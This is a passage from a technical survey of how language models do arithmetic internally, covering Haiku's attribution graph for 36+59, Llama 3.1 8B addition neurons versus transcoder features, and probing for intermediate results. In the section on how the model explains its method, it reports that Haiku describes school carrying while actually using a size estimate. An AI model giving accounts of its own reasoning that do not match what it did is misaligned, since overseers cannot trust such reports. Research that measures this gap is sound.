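| Both operands (lookup table) | a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 | a number near 36 plus one near 60 |
| Result | the sum ends in 5 | the sum is near 92 |

Ameisen and colleagues also distinguish a path with precision between these two, which helps narrow down the size of the sum. The size labels mark only the rough centres of blurred ranges, so "near 36" and "near 60" can lead to "near 92" even though 36 + 60 is 96.

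The paths meet in features for sums ending in the two digits 95, and these features raise the score of the answer. Neither path could produce 95 alone, because the ones-digit path leaves 85, 95 and 105 equally likely and the size estimate leaves a range of neighbouring numbers. Together they are enough because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate can be off by several units without changing the answer. For example, an estimate of 92 still gives 95, which is three away, rather than 85, which is seven away.

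This also explains how the model can add without carrying. In the method taught at school, 6 + 9 = 15 puts a 5 in the ones column and carries a 1 to the tens column, where 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. In the graph, the path that estimates the sum's size uses each operand as a whole rather than digit by digit. Its estimate of 92 already includes the extra ten, so the model doesn't need a separate feature to carry it.

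Each box in the published diagram is a supernode, a group of similar features that Ameisen and colleagues merged by hand. They tried grouping features automatically, for example by the similarity of their decoder vectors, but found no method that worked for all the cases they wanted to explain. They also left out features they call "boring", many of which represent only that the prompt contains arithmetic or that the next token should be a number. The model needs these features to answer at all, but they don't affect which number it gives. The researchers did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the remaining boxes could explain on their own.

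### Why the model needs an intermediate step

Ameisen and colleagues show that a single feature can't compute directly from the operands whether the sum ends in 5, because of what they call the parallelogram constraint.

A transcoder feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. If each operand contributes separately, the total for the sum $a + b$ has the form

$$f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$$

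where $u(a)$ is the contribution of the first operand, $v(b)$ that of the second, and $c$ a constant. Now take any two sums, $x + y$ and $z + w$, and exchange their second operands. The same four contributions appear on both sides, so

$$f(x, y) + f(z, w) = f(x, w) + f(z, y)$$

Suppose the feature is active on both original sums. Then both terms on the left exceed the threshold $\theta$, so their total exceeds $2\theta$. The terms on the right have the same total, so they can't both be $\theta$ or less. The feature must therefore also be active on $x + w$ or $z + y$. In an operand plot, the four sums are the corners of a rectangle, and a feature active at two opposite corners must be active at a third.

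A general "sum is 5" feature would break this rule. It would have to be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but exchanging the second operands gives 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so it would also be active on a sum of 4 or a sum of 6. For example, suppose the threshold is 1 and the feature receives 1.2 on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. It then receives a total of 2.4 across 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so it receives at least 1.2 on one of them.

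A lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 avoids the problem. A first operand ending in 6 could contribute 1, a second operand ending in 9 could contribute 1, and everything else 0, with the feature active when the total exceeds 1.5. The feature is then active on 36 + 59 and 46 + 19. It should also be active when the second operands are swapped, giving 36 + 19 and 46 + 59, because these also combine a 6 with a 9. In a second step, a feature for "the sum ends in 5" can combine the outputs of the lookup-table features for 0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 6 and 9, and 7 and 8.

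The 6 + 9 feature that Lindsey and colleagues describe responds to the two digits in either order. By the same argument, a feature computed in a single step that is active on both 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 must also be active on 6 + 6 or 9 + 9. A feature that is inactive on both 6 + 6 and 9 + 9 needs an earlier nonlinear step, which the "add" features could supply.

The constraint proves that the model needs an intermediate step, but not necessarily a lookup table. One feature can detect sums above 4 and another can detect sums above 5, since both are simple thresholds. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only sums of 5. However, this method would require the model to represent the size of numbers more precisely than GPT-J does. Looking up digits and combining the result with a rough estimate of size tolerates much more error.

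The argument also depends on the architecture, since it covers only transcoder features and neurons that apply a nonlinear function to a plain sum of inputs. In models like Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP neuron multiplies two such sums. For whole numbers $a$ and $b$, a product like $(a + b - 4)(6 - a - b)$ is positive only when $a + b = 5$, so one neuron could detect that sum directly. A transcoder trained to imitate the neuron would still need intermediate features, so the lookup table would come from the transcoder and not from the model.

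### Suppressing parts of the circuit

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph by changing features in Haiku itself. For each supernode, they reversed the sign of its features' activations and measured the effect on later supernodes and on the answer.

Suppressing the last-digit features of either operand weakened the whole ones-digit path, including the 6 + 9 lookup-table features and the features for sums ending in 5 and in 95. The features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of the operands weakened the features for the size of the sum, but the ones-digit path remained. This is good evidence that the two paths operate largely separately.

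The changes to the answer are harder to interpret. When "ends in 6" was suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the 8 could come from adding the remaining 9 to itself (9 + 9 = 18). By that logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues report both results and warn against reading too much into such numerical patterns. The separation of the two paths predicts that both answers would be in the nineties with a wrong last digit, but neither experiment explains why that digit was an 8 or a 1.

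Suppressing features further along the paths made the answer less certain. Without the 6 + 9 lookup-table features, the model's probability spread over a range of about five numbers. The remaining paths can apparently narrow the sum to this range, which contains at most one number ending in 5. Suppressing the features for sums ending in 95 spread the probability over a wider band. The researchers suspect this band comes from the "near 92" features.

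These tests are coarse. The researchers usually changed several features at once, tried different ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect. They checked only whether the effects went in the predicted direction, although the graph gives a numerical prediction for each connection. A broader test by Ameisen and colleagues gives some reassurance. On 20 varied prompts, they ablated each feature in the graph in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph assigned to it. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked all the effects correctly.

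### The same connections in other sums

An attribution graph applies to one prompt, so the connections for 36 + 59 could be specific to that sum. The virtual weights between features can be used to check this, because the part of each weight that runs directly along the residual stream is the same on every prompt. These weights are hard to interpret on their own because millions of features share the residual stream, and two features can have a large virtual weight between them even if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues reduced this interference by keeping only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums.

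Most of the remaining connections are consistent with the operand plots. For example, features for producing a number ending in 5 receive input from lookup-table features for digits whose sum ends in 5, such as 6 and 9 or 7 and 8. The lookup-table features also affect the output directly. The one for 6 and 9 raises the scores of numbers ending in 5 even without the sum features. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers.

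These results agree with the "bag of heuristics" account and also show how the rules connect. Ameisen and colleagues propose the name "Graph of Heuristics" instead, because rules about the operands feed into rules about the result, and rough rules feed into more exact ones.

The features only partly match the periodic code. Those for last digits and for size resemble parts of the helix, but Haiku also has features that respond most strongly to numbers starting with 9 or with 95, and a few waves with fixed periods can't describe these well. Another feature responds most strongly to "simple" numbers, including small numbers, multiples of 100 and 360. The researchers could not interpret some of the roughly periodic features and think a few may be side effects of how the transcoder splits up a periodic representation.

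### The 6 + 9 feature outside arithmetic

Lindsey and colleagues looked at ordinary texts in which the 6 + 9 lookup-table feature was active. Many did not look like arithmetic, but they often contained clues that a number ending in 5 would come next.

One text is a badly scanned table of astronomical measurements. Each row gives the start and end of a measurement period, and the previous periods lasted 38 to 39 minutes. The feature was most active just before the end minute in a row where the period began at minute 6 and ended at minute 45 (6 + 39 = 45). Another text is a business table in which the cost rises by about $9,000 per row, from $26,880 to $35,820, so the relevant sum is presumably 26 + 9 = 35, in thousands.

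The most surprising cases are academic citations, including one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959. For volume 36, the sum is 36 + 1959 = 1995, which is almost the same as the sum in the original prompt. The attribution graph for this citation contains five features that the researchers recognised from the plain arithmetic prompts. These features combine with two groups of features about journals, one for journals founded around 1960 and one for journals founded in a year ending in 0.

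The researchers then suppressed the 6 + 9 feature in the citation example. This had only a weak direct effect on the predicted year, but it weakened the sum features enough to change the prediction. When they replaced the feature with a lookup-table feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, matching the last digit of 9 + 9 = 18. This result is cleaner than the 98 and 91 above because the researchers chose in advance which digits the model should add, and the prediction changed to match.

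So Haiku uses the same feature in a plain sum and in a citation. The evidence from the two tables is weaker, since the researchers report only that the feature was active there, not that changing it altered the prediction. They also found these texts by looking for places where the feature was active, and they don't say how often it is active when no sum explains it.

Before the addition features can contribute in such a text, the model has to identify the task as addition and select the numbers to add. The *Polymer* citation contains no plus sign and doesn't mention 1959. It also includes a page number, 837, which the model has to exclude from the sum. Lindsey and colleagues leave explaining how the model does this to future work. The answer probably lies in the attention patterns, which attribution graphs don't explain.

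The same features can also produce a sum that the model needs only as an intermediate result, as in (4 + 5) × 3.

### How the model explains its method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the sum in a conversation, then asked it to describe briefly how it got 95. It replied that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. To check whether the model calculates differently in a conversation, they computed an attribution graph for the answer 95 in this longer prompt. The graph contained the same kinds of features as before: operand, "add", lookup-table and sum features.

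The model's explanation is partly right. The model does combine the last digits separately, and the 6 + 9 lookup-table feature corresponds to the first step in the explanation. But the graph has no feature for a carried 1 and no separate addition of the tens digits. Instead, the model uses an estimate of the sum's size, which the explanation omits. Since the graph is incomplete, it can't rule out some carrying that the transcoder failed to capture, but any such carrying would have to exist alongside the path for size, which the interventions support.

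Anthropic concludes that Claude seems to be unaware of the strategies it learned for mental arithmetic. It proposes that the model learns to explain addition and to perform it through separate processes. The model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations that people have written, most of which presumably describe carrying. It learns to add as training adjusts its weights until it predicts the right number, which doesn't require it to use the written method. This is plausible, but Anthropic bases it on a single exchange and traced only the answer, 95. Tracing the words of the explanation would have been the way to find out where the explanation came from.

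## Addition in Llama 3.1 8B: extracted features compared with single neurons

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers can't compare the features in its graph for 36 + 59 with the model's neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has open weights, and two 2026 preprints examine the same step of its addition, one using neurons and the other using transcoder features, so comparing them shows what the transcoder adds.

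### Locating the sum at layer 18

Feucht and colleagues, who found Llama's 28 addition neurons with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, did not begin with neurons. They first searched for the part of the residual stream that holds the sum, using distributed alignment search, a kind of patching that replaces an activation along only a few directions. Let $h_o$ be the activation at the last token of "2+4=" and $h_c$ the one at the last token of "6+8=". The patched activation is

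$$h = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o)$$

where the columns of $R$ are $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1. Along these directions, $h$ has the values of the second prompt, and everywhere else it keeps those of the first. For example, if activations had three dimensions and $R$ selected the first two, patching (3, 1, 7) with (5, 2, 4) would give (5, 2, 7).

Training adjusts only $R$, not the model's weights, until the patched model answers 14 instead of 6. The researchers trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts, tested on 512 others, and repeated the search after every attention and MLP layer. Patching 16 of the 4,096 dimensions just after the MLP in layer 18 transferred the sum in 96.6% of test pairs. They tried no more than 16, so the result doesn't show how many dimensions the model uses.

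They ran the same search for the operands. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, they could swap either operand on its own in at least 93% of test pairs just before this MLP, but far less reliably after it, as one would expect if the MLP combines the two. In plain addition, swapping one operand worked in only 62 to 64% of pairs even before the MLP, so the model may have partly combined the operands by then.

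To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output direction $d$ lies in the 16-dimensional subspace:

$$\omega(d) = \frac{\lVert R^\top d \rVert}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

A random direction would score about $\sqrt{16/4096} \approx 0.06$. The researchers set a threshold of 0.4 by eye, and 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, passed it. This threshold is looser than it may seem, because a neuron that scores 0.4 has only 16% of its squared length inside the subspace.

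Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy on sums of two numbers up to 100 from 94.6% to 24.1%. When they were kept and every other neuron in layer 18 was set to zero, accuracy was 86.4%. Most of the additional errors involved two large operands, so the list probably lacks some neurons with long periods. Both experiments left the other layers intact. The circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B includes neurons from layer 16 to the last layer. The two findings are compatible if layer 18 computes the sum and later layers convert it into an answer.

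Each neuron multiplies two factors, the first of which is called the gate. In questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have a gate that depends mainly on one operand and a second factor that depends mainly on the other. In one of them, the gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second factor responds when the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. This neuron resembles a lookup-table feature in Haiku, except that it writes its part of the sum directly, without a separate feature for the result. On plain sums, both factors depend on both operands in all 28 neurons.

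### The same layer through three transcoders

Stepan Shabalin of Anthropic's fellowship programme and Mateusz Piotrowski of Anthropic studied the same layer in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, an October 2026 preprint. They used their own transcoder, with 262,144 features, and two from the public LlamaScope collection, with 32,768 and 131,072. They selected addition features whose decoder vectors scored above 0.4, the same criterion Feucht and colleagues had used for neurons. This gave 50, 48 and 87 features respectively, with the same periods as the neurons.

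Next, they checked how closely these features match single neurons. A match isn't obvious, since a transcoder feature has one encoder vector while a neuron in Llama multiplies two readings, $g$ and $u$. But when the activation is large, the neuron's value is close to

$$g\,u = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\right]$$

which is strongly positive when $g+u$ is large and strongly negative when $g-u$ is large. The researchers therefore treat each neuron as two features, one for positive and one for negative values, each with its own input direction.

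In the widest LlamaScope transcoder, 63 of the 87 features have a decoder vector whose cosine similarity to a neuron's output direction is above 0.7. Over the grid of operand pairs, the activations of these features and their matching neurons have an average correlation of 0.78. The other 24 features match less well, and only 10 of them are active on sums. None of those 10 follows a single neuron, but the activations of all 28 neurons together predict the features' activations.

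To test whether the model's answers depend on these features, Shabalin and Piotrowski subtracted the features' contributions from the output of the real MLP. They also repeated the neuron experiment, with nearly the same result as before:

| Removed from layer 18 | Accuracy on sums |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 features closest to neurons | 75.2% |
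| The same 63, with their contributions reversed | 43.7% |
| The other 24 features | no noticeable change |

So removing 87 features does slightly less damage than removing 28 neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only the 63 features similar to neurons have strong effects, and that the other 24 are artefacts of incomplete training. The results only partly support this, because removing the 63 features lowers accuracy by 19 percentage points, and removing the 24 as well lowers it by another 45. Losing the weaker signal from the 24 may change the top answer only when the strong signal from the 63 is gone. If so, the 24 features capture part of what the neurons write, in a form that no single neuron matches.

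The comparison also favours the neurons by design. The researchers kept only features that write to a subspace already tied to the 28 neurons, so they could not have found an addition feature that the neuron study had missed.

### How many transcoder features are neurons

Arithmetic is one of several case studies in the preprint, which compares 13 open transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder vectors closely match those of the same neuron. In the second half of the model's layers, neuron features make up more than half of the active features in seven of the 13 transcoders. The share is 34% in the smaller LlamaScope transcoder for Llama 3.1 8B, so the overlap between features and neurons is probably unusually high for addition.

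The non-neuron features seem less firmly tied to the model. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, varying only the random starting weights within each pair. When each transcoder had about 260,000 features, about 20,000 appeared in both, and most of these were neuron features. The researchers also compared how the outputs of the real MLP and a transcoder change when the input changes slightly. The neuron features alone matched the MLP's response as well as the full transcoder did, with a similarity of about 0.3, while the other features reached only about 0.05.

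However, the result on recurrence depends on the training method. It comes from transcoders that keep a fixed number of active features. With JumpReLU, 67,000 features recurred, and only 13,000 of them were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for the rest, which recur so reliably that they are hard to dismiss as accidents of training.

Transcoders also have clear advantages for narrow concepts. For 1,500 common word pairs such as "social security", the researchers selected the single feature or neuron that best detected each pair. The text that most activated the transcoder feature contained the pair in 76% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each respond to several unrelated things, whereas the transcoder had features specifically for red.

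### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

Each transcoder above approximates a single layer. The cross-layer transcoders that Anthropic used for Haiku can also leave out a stage of a calculation that spans several layers.

When Feucht and colleagues patched Llama's layer-18 activation for "six months after August" into a plain addition prompt, the model tended to output 14. August is month 8, so Llama first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 into February. Even on questions Llama got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the patch revealed the correct sum in 63% of trials. In those cases Llama made its mistake after the addition, which a graph without the sum could not show.

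*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), by Georg Lange and colleagues, describes how such a gap can arise. It began as an online post, and the machine-learning conference ICML lists it for 2026. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. Its four inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false, and it checks whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and also exactly one of $c$ and $d$. The first layer computes

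$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

and the second combines them:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

Take $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$ and $d = -1$. Then $e$ and $g$ are 1, $f$ and $h$ are 0, and $i$ is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which means true. If $b$ changes to 1, $e$ becomes 0 and so does $i$. The final answer depends on the inputs only through the four intermediate values.

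Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly using only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each detect one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and they write the intermediate values and the final answer at once. In a graph built from these features, $i$ is computed directly from the inputs, without $e$ or $g$. Ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer of the same network, kept the two steps separate.

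The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. It depends on how active a feature is and on the combined length of its decoder vectors for all layers, which grows slowly as vectors are added. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the combined length is $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$, whereas four separate features writing one such vector each would have a total of 4. Once an early feature is active, letting it write to later layers therefore adds less to the penalty than activating new features there.

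Real models show signs of the same tendency. In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders trained in a matching way had similar numbers throughout. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base with 360 active features per token, divided among 36 layers without a fixed number for each. The third layer received 13.8 on average and the last only 0.9, because earlier features had partly taken over the last layers' outputs. In both cases, the transcoder may only be merging layers that repeat the same signal, so neither result proves that it omits a real step.

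One reader of the original post objected that a single layer can compute the toy function, so a one-layer explanation of it could be adequate. Lange replied that the network has two steps, and that a transcoder is supposed to reveal how the model solves the task, not just reproduce its output. Another reader suggested judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour on new kinds of input. Lange agreed that this would be a useful test but considered it too weak as a definition. Two models could multiply all numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the school method, and their outputs would match on every input.

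So the absence of a step, such as carrying, from the Haiku graph is weaker evidence than its presence would be. In the toy case, the eight features form a lookup table that the network itself doesn't contain, and the same could be true of the lookup-table features in Haiku. The experiments on Haiku show that the 6 + 9 feature affects its answers, but not whether the model has a distinct unit for that feature.

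Per-layer transcoders avoid skipping between layers, but they may still learn the wrong mechanism within a layer. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread report that transcoders can learn a different mechanism even for simple computations such as the absolute value of a number, which two neurons can compute exactly as $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$.

### Choosing between neurons and features

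For small sums in Llama 3.1 8B, neurons are the better starting point. They need no extra training, they don't depend on a random seed, and 28 of them account for more of the model's accuracy than 87 transcoder features do. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces 10,000 sums in the instruction-tuned version of the same model and finds the kinds of features that Anthropic found in Haiku, with some neurons tracking the last digit of the sum and others its tens digit.

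That search looked for neurons that matched a list of arithmetic properties, and Feucht and colleagues likewise knew they were looking for a sum. Without such a target, a researcher must infer what each unit represents from examples, and extracted features are usually easier to label than neurons. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that SAE features score much higher than neurons when a language model judges how well a description fits, even if only the most active neurons are counted. Shabalin and Piotrowski found neurons about as interpretable as transcoder features when they looked only at the strongest activations, but noticeably less interpretable over the full range of activations.

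Addition at layer 18 is also an unusually favourable case for neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose it because its mechanism was already so clean. The operands are single tokens, the result has regular periods, and the layer is just past the middle of the model, where neuron features are becoming common. In earlier layers, neuron features are a smaller share of the features in attribution graphs, at most a third in the transcoders tested, so neurons may be a poorer guide to how a model processes the text of a problem.

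Understanding the addition circuit, even in detail, explains only part of how the model solves word problems. Llama answers 81% of simple questions about adding months correctly. When Feucht and colleagues phrased the same calculations as questions about when a pregnant woman will give birth, it answered only 19% correctly. The numbers to add were the same, so most of these failures probably come from how the model processes the question or converts the sum into a month.

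## Intermediate results that the model does not write down

In "36+59=", the sum is the answer, so features for the sum can directly raise the score of the right token. In (4 + 5) × 3, the same behaviour would produce a mistake, because the model must multiply the sum by 3 without writing it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku this problem as "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", written like a line of code, and it answered 27 without writing any steps.

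The attribution graph contains lookup-table features for 4 + 5 and 3 × 9. The "4 + 5" features raise the score of "9", which would be correct if the expression ended there, but they also activate features that use 9 as an input to the multiplication. The "3 × 9" feature also receives input from features for multiplying by 3 and for multiples of 9.

Which effect is stronger depends on the rest of the expression. When a sum will be multiplied by another number, a group of "expression type" features responds. These features strengthen both lookup-table features and activate a feature that appears to represent 9 as an intermediate result. This feature lowers the score of "9", so it may help stop the model from answering too early. But the effect is weak, and the strongest inputs that lower the score of "9" come from error nodes. The graph therefore explains less about why Haiku doesn't say 9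 than about how it could reach 27.

The graph also covers only one prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues call it suggestive. They tested a similar graph about state capitals more thoroughly. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and when they replaced its features for Texas with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". They don't report the equivalent test for the arithmetic prompt, which would be to replace the "4 + 5" features with those for 4 + 4 and see whether the answer becomes 24.

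### Following the calculation through the layers

A simpler way to look for the 9 is to apply the logit lens to many expressions. Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) did this with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*. They wrote 8,547 expressions with three numbers from 1 to 9 and two operators, such as "2 + 3 * 3 =", with and without brackets. They analysed only the 4,401 that the model answered correctly.

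In 63.6% of these problems, the intermediate result, such as the 9 from 3 × 3, became the top token under the logit lens at layer 16 or later. It always reached the top after an MLP and not after attention, as one would expect if attention gathers the numbers and MLPs combine them. The figure may be somewhat too high, because the intermediate result can coincide with a number in the prompt. In 4 × 1 + 3, for example, a 4 in the middle layers could be either the product or a copy of the first operand. In the other 36.4%, the model may have skipped the step or stored the result in a form that the logit lens can't detect.

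Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the intermediate result, and these did well from the earliest layers on. That is less impressive than it sounds. Write the factors of a product as $5+u$ and $5+v$, where $u$ and $v$ are their distances from 5:

$$(5+u)(5+v) = 25 + 5u + 5v + uv$$

Over all pairs of numbers $u$ and $v$ from 1 to 9, $5u + 5v$ accounts for 88% of the variance of the product $uv$. A probe with access to only the two numbers could therefore reach an $R^2$ of 0.88 for products, and 1 for sums, before the model had calculated either.

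Another probe predicted with 100% accuracy whether the model should evaluate an operator first or second. But the operators and brackets determine this order, so the probe may only have been detecting these symbols.

To change the order of operations, the researchers exchanged parts of the activations of "+" and "*". In "3 + 4 * 5 =", working from left to right would give 35 instead of 23. They ranked the individual numbers in the activations by how much exchanging each one raised the score of the left-to-right answer, then exchanged enough of the top-ranked ones to make that answer the model's first choice. This worked "in multiple instances", but they give no success rate. Because they chose the numbers for their effect on one wrong answer, the experiment is weak evidence that those numbers represent precedence in general.

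Another experiment removed attention from one layer at a time. Removing it from the first layer made 95.7% of the answers wrong, but this shows little about precedence because the model needs attention there for much else. Removing it from later layers made the intermediate result appear less often. The paper is inconsistent about which layers are most important, listing 5, 11 and 19 in one place and 9, 13 and 19 in another.

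*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, April 2026) found less evidence of intermediate results, mainly because its model rarely solved problems that need them. The study applied the logit lens to GPT-NeoX-20B, a model from 2022. For sums below 100, the correct answer appeared as early as layer 26 of 44 and became the top token around layers 32 to 34. For larger sums, it appeared around layers 35 to 40, with a final jump in the last layer. If one addition takes that many layers, few remain for a second step.

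On problems with three numbers, such as 75 + 16 − 48, the model scored at most 12%. In 62% of these problems, the researchers could detect at most one of the three numbers arriving at the last token through attention. So the model seems to fail before it has the inputs for an intermediate result. The finding for Llama comes only from problems that Llama solved, so this result doesn't contradict it.

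Both studies depend on a lens that treats every layer as if it used the same directions as the last one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) introduces a Jacobian lens, which corrects for this. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the residual stream affects the final layer at the same token and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. This gives a matrix $J_\ell$ that translates layer $\ell$ into the form the final layer uses:

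$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that converts the final activation into logits, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. The lens finds meaningful words in earlier layers, where the logit lens returns noise. When the researchers suppressed the representations it finds, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly on more complex internal reasoning. For arithmetic, the lens should miss fewer intermediate results than the logit lens, but its basic form covers only single-token results.

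### Whether the model solves the first step while reading

The logit lens shows at which layer a result appears. Where in the text the model computes it is a separate question. Given b = 3 + 4 and asked for a = 9 − b, the model could work out 7 as soon as it has read the first equation, or only when it needs the value.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, which later appeared in the peer-reviewed Findings of EACL 2026, studied this with problems of the form

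$$a = k \pm b, \qquad b = d_1 \pm d_2$$

where all values are single digits. The prompt gives both equations, asks for a, and includes three worked examples. The model then writes a solution that restates the equations, works out b, and substitutes it into the equation for a.

The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every token, layer and variable, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. No expression such as 3 + 4 occurred in both sets. They counted a value as computed once a probe read it with more than 90% accuracy. Before the written solution in Qwen2.5-7B, the best probes read b with 50.5% accuracy and a with 17.9%. During the solution, probes read both values with at least 97% accuracy. The other eight models, which had 3 to 34 billion parameters, gave similar results. Before the solution, accuracy in these models was at most 67.4% for b and 26% for a.

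Kudo and colleagues conclude that the models have not computed even b by the end of the input. They find the same pattern in problems with one to three steps and in problems with the equations in a different order.

One of their comparisons suggests a different reading of the 50%. Some problems included an extra equation, such as c = 4 + 5, that the answer did not depend on. Before the solution, probes read the unnecessary c with 43.7% accuracy and the necessary b with 47.7%. If partial accuracy meant that the model had started the necessary steps, the gap should be larger. The similar scores suggest that the probes detected something present for any pair of digits, such as the digits themselves.

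Patching supports a narrower version of the conclusion. Kudo and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B's activations with those from another problem, one equation and four layers at a time, while keeping the text of the written solution fixed. Replacing the activations at "b = 3 + 4" in the prompt had almost no effect on the 7 that the model later wrote, but replacing them where the written solution repeats the equation changed it. In some other model families, replacing the prompt activations had a weak effect. So when the solution repeats the equation, Qwen takes the result from the repetition, though it could still have computed 7 earlier without using it.

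A probe can also read a value that the model then fails to output. When Llama 3.2 3B wrote a wrong answer, the probe had often read the correct value at an earlier token.

### Why a probe cannot settle when the model computed b

A linear probe can add copied operands itself, and so can probes like those of Kudo and colleagues, which pick one of ten digits. If $t$ is the sum of the probe's readings for the 3 and the 4, here 7, it can give each possible value $s$ the score

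$$\text{score}(s) = s\,t - \tfrac{1}{2}s^2$$

The value 7 scores 49 − 24.5 = 24.5, while 6 and 8 both score 24, so the probe outputs 7. Kudo and colleagues used different expressions for training and testing, but that can't prevent a probe from getting its output this way.

Changing one digit is a start. If the prompt says b = 3 + 3 instead of b = 3 + 4, then b falls from 7 to 6 and a rises from 2 to 3. Any later difference between the activations of this minimal pair comes from that digit, but it can take several forms:

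- The activation may contain a copy of the digit, which is now 3 instead of 4.
- It may contain a mixture of the two operands, which changes with every pair but does not single out their sum.
- It may contain the computed value of b, which is now 6 instead of 7.
- It may contain the answer, from which a probe could work backwards to b.

Only the third case would show that the model had computed the intermediate result. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026), a preprint dated 13 November by a single independent researcher, sets out tests to tell these cases apart and applies them to the math problems used by Kudo and colleagues.

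### A copied digit that standard probes miss

Merin first tested how well probes read something simpler, a digit in the prompt. For each of 77 GSM8K questions, Merin wrote ten versions that differed only in the last digit of one number, and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. Subtracting the average of the ten activations from each one removes what the versions share and leaves mainly the effect of the digit.

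A probe trained on these differences predicted the digit in new questions with an average accuracy of 0.79 to 0.88 in three models and 0.92 to 0.97 in a fourth. A standard probe, which uses one prompt at a time, scored between 0.12 and 0.27 on the same models, where guessing gives 0.10. More training data helped, but the best standard probe reached only 0.52 after about 45,000 questions.

The digit is hard to read because it changes the activation so little. In Ouro-1.4B, activations varied only 5 to 7% as much across the ten versions of a question as they did across different questions. A standard probe has to find this small change among the other differences between questions. The minimal-pair probe avoids this problem but needs several versions of the same question. It can therefore show that a digit is present but cannot read it from a single new prompt.

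A failed probe is only weak evidence that a value is absent. Probes can detect information from irrelevant tokens, so a successful probe is only weak evidence that the model computed the value. When Merin added a sentence about 43 red benches in a park, a probe could read the colour word at the last token in Ouro-1.4B with an accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00.

The second problem matters more for the results of Kudo and colleagues. Their prompts all have the same form, and standard probes work much better on such prompts. A standard probe read both operands almost perfectly in plain questions such as "What is 247 plus 580?". A probe for b can probably do the same with its two digits, so the probe's partial success is hard to interpret.

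### Testing for copies, mixtures and computed values

Merin's first safeguard is a copy ceiling, the accuracy that a probe for the candidate value reaches when given only the digits from the prompt. A probe on the model's activation has to beat this ceiling to show that the activation contains more than copies of those digits.

The test needs a value that copies alone can't fully determine. A plain sum would leave no room for improvement, as the scores above show. The remainder when the sum is divided by 5 is a better target, because separate contributions from the two digits can't give the right remainder for every pair, just as they can't make a single feature in Haiku detect sums that end in 5.

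Exceeding the ceiling shows only that the model has combined the digits. It could have formed a generic mixture from which a probe can read the sum, the difference and many other functions of the two digits. Merin therefore changes the operation while keeping the digits the same. For example, b is 7 in b = 4 + 3 and 1 in b = 4 − 3. If the model has computed b, its activation should vary mainly with the sum in addition problems and with the difference in subtraction problems.

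To measure this, Merin removes everything that copies of the digits can explain and calculates how much of the remaining variance the sum and the difference each account for. Let $D_+$ be the lead of the sum over the difference in plus problems, and $D_-$ the lead of the difference over the sum in minus problems. The score is

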